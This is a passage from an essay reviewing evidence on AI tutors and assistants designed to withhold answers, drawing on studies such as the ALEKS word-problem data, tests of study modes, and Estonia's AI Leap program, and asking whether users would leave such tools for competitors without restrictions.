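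The dropouts make all these comparisons less certain, because people who finished differed from those who quit. BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink greatly or reverse.

BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone two new problems similar to the earlier ones. The groups did not differ significantly. After a few minutes with the AI, people had neither learned to avoid these mistakes nor become more prone to them.

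### Careful checking and growing delegation

These interruptions mostly target uncritical acceptance rather than how much the office worker delegates. Better checking could increase delegation. If the assistant marks its lowest-confidence sentences, she can fix them quickly, which makes delegating the next email more worthwhile for her.

Researchers have to follow people for months to find out whether a design slows a gradual rise in reliance on AI. The evidence covering the longest period comes from an inconvenience that nobody designed for this purpose. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes how Rismanchian and colleagues compared two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem straight into a chatbot, but for a graphing problem they have to upload a screenshot and then redraw the chatbot's graph by hand in ALEKS.

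From early 2023, students spent less and less time on word problems, and the gap with graphing problems widened every quarter. By late 2025, time per word problem had fallen by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, while time on graphing problems had hardly changed. On supervised placement tests, students' accuracy on these word problems fell from about 80% to about 60%, while their graphing results did not decline.

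We would expect this pattern if a moderate inconvenience were enough to keep many students from delegating. But the researchers could not see whether anyone used AI, and chatbots may have been worse at graphs. Redrawing a graph is also more than a small inconvenience, since the student does some of the work herself. An AI agent that can operate a web browser would remove that obstacle.

The Turkish experiment comes closest to a designed test of the same question, because students used the guarded tutor repeatedly and asked it for answers less over time. But it had only four sessions, and a teacher and a staff member made sure nobody opened another website.

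### Study modes

AI companies now offer their own versions of the guarded tutor, including OpenAI's study mode, Anthropic's learning mode and Google's guided learning. These rely largely on written instructions to an ordinary model, which the model doesn't always follow. *TeachLM* (2025) reports dozens of informal test conversations with all three, in which the models often gave away answers and handled confusion badly. The team that ran the tests was developing its own tutor model, and the companies have since replaced the models tested.

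In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, Pisan (2026) likewise found that a prompt alone doesn't reliably keep a model from giving in to a frustrated student. His programming tutor also uses ordinary software, rather than a language model, to limit how much help a student may get on each turn, on an eight-level scale. Another program strips out solution code, and a second language model reviews risky replies. As Pisan fixed one kind of leak, a subtler one appeared. The tutor first gave away solutions, then named the exact bug, and then cited too many general facts. It eventually met all four of his criteria, but these measured what the tutor gave away rather than what students learned.

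OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized study of whether study mode improves learning. Over 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used Google and YouTube without AI. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

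No group in this study used ordinary ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether study mode is better for learning than the product most students already use. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial with the same limitation. The trial compared LearnLM, Google's model for tutoring, working under a human tutor's supervision, with human tutors alone and with prewritten hints, but not with an ordinary chatbot.

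None of the companies seems to have published how many users leave these modes on. When OpenAI launched study mode, users had to choose it from a menu, so a student who turned it on had already decided to work harder, at least for the moment. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT's New Study Mode Could Help Students Actually Learn*, users could also switch it off at any time. In the programming lab where students could remove a guardrail with one button, half of them did so at least once.

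Teachers can also train students instead of changing the assistant. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of statistics students in Tehran the same AI model for practice, but taught one group six rules for using it, such as asking for reasoning before answers. In their chats, the trained students followed an average of 3.2 rules and the others 2.4. The paper also reports much larger differences, but only after the researchers moved four students between groups based on their behavior. The final analysis included only 37 students, some of them in a group without AI, which is too few to tell whether the training improved students' unaided work.

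### Would people leave an assistant that withholds answers?

Estonia's national AI Leap program has adapted a version of ChatGPT for schools so that it guides students with questions. The program's head, Ivo Visak, says in ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* that students already have a device that answers everything, and "now we're suddenly offering a model that asks you annoying ...". A staff member at a Tallinn high school told The Innovator that most of her students want to keep using the programs they already use.

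In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), an American instructor describes a guarded chatbot that he built for his class of about fifteen. He thought it was excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unguarded model was "two browser tabs away". He had no systematic data, and only one student answered his survey.

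The email example shows how little friction a company can impose if users can leave. Suppose the worker's assistant has the 3-point delay, but she can switch to an unrestricted competitor for half a point of trouble. She will switch each time and end up delegating 88% of her emails instead of 25%. She averages 6.25 points, hardly more than with no delay. Explanations that accompany a finished draft would not drive her away, since she can ignore them. But a meliorator probably would ignore them, because that saves time now.

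Students often say they want to do the thinking themselves. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, only 3% of the 330 students surveyed wanted a tutor to give them the correct answer directly, and 74% most wanted help when they were stuck partway through a problem. These answers may not predict what students do right before a deadline, but they suggest there is a market for tutors that give hints.

Withholding answers may also put people off less than requiring them to use an AI. In BIT's experiment, the completion rate was 13 percentage points lower when people had to message the AI than when messaging was optional. Replacing the AI's answers with questions lowered the rate by another 5 points. However, the participants were paid to complete a short survey, whereas customers could switch to a competing product.

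Students in the Turkish experiment even seemed to prefer the guarded tutor. The researchers asked how much exam time they would trade for AI help. Users of the plain assistant offered about two minutes more than the control group, and users of the guarded tutor offered almost four. But the guarded tutor had the correct solutions, while the plain assistant was wrong about half the time. Ordinary assistants now get school mathematics right, so a company can't count on a guarded tutor being more accurate.

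People may use an assistant less because they need it less, not because they have left for a competitor. In *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026), about 61% of 11,406 students tried an AI tutor, and half of those had five or fewer sessions. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, although some students used it more and more. A company that judged the tutor by total use would consider it more successful with students who came to depend on it than with those who stopped needing it.

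Schools can reduce the competition by controlling which tools students use in class, as the Turkish school did, but they have little control over homework. *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* (Thian) reports that about 20,000 Estonian students were taking part in AI Leap by March 2026, and that researchers at the University of Tartu were studying how the app affects their development. That figure doesn't measure how many students choose the app over ordinary ChatGPT at home.

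An assistant that withheld help on every task would also block a lot of sensible delegation by adults at work. Rismanchian, who led the ALEKS study, had been using ChatGPT to polish his English. "I realized that I cannot write anymore," he told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report. He stopped using AI for writing but kept using it for code. A better assistant for someone like him might let him name the skills he wants to keep, then give hints on those and finished work on everything else. He would still have to resist turning that setting off.
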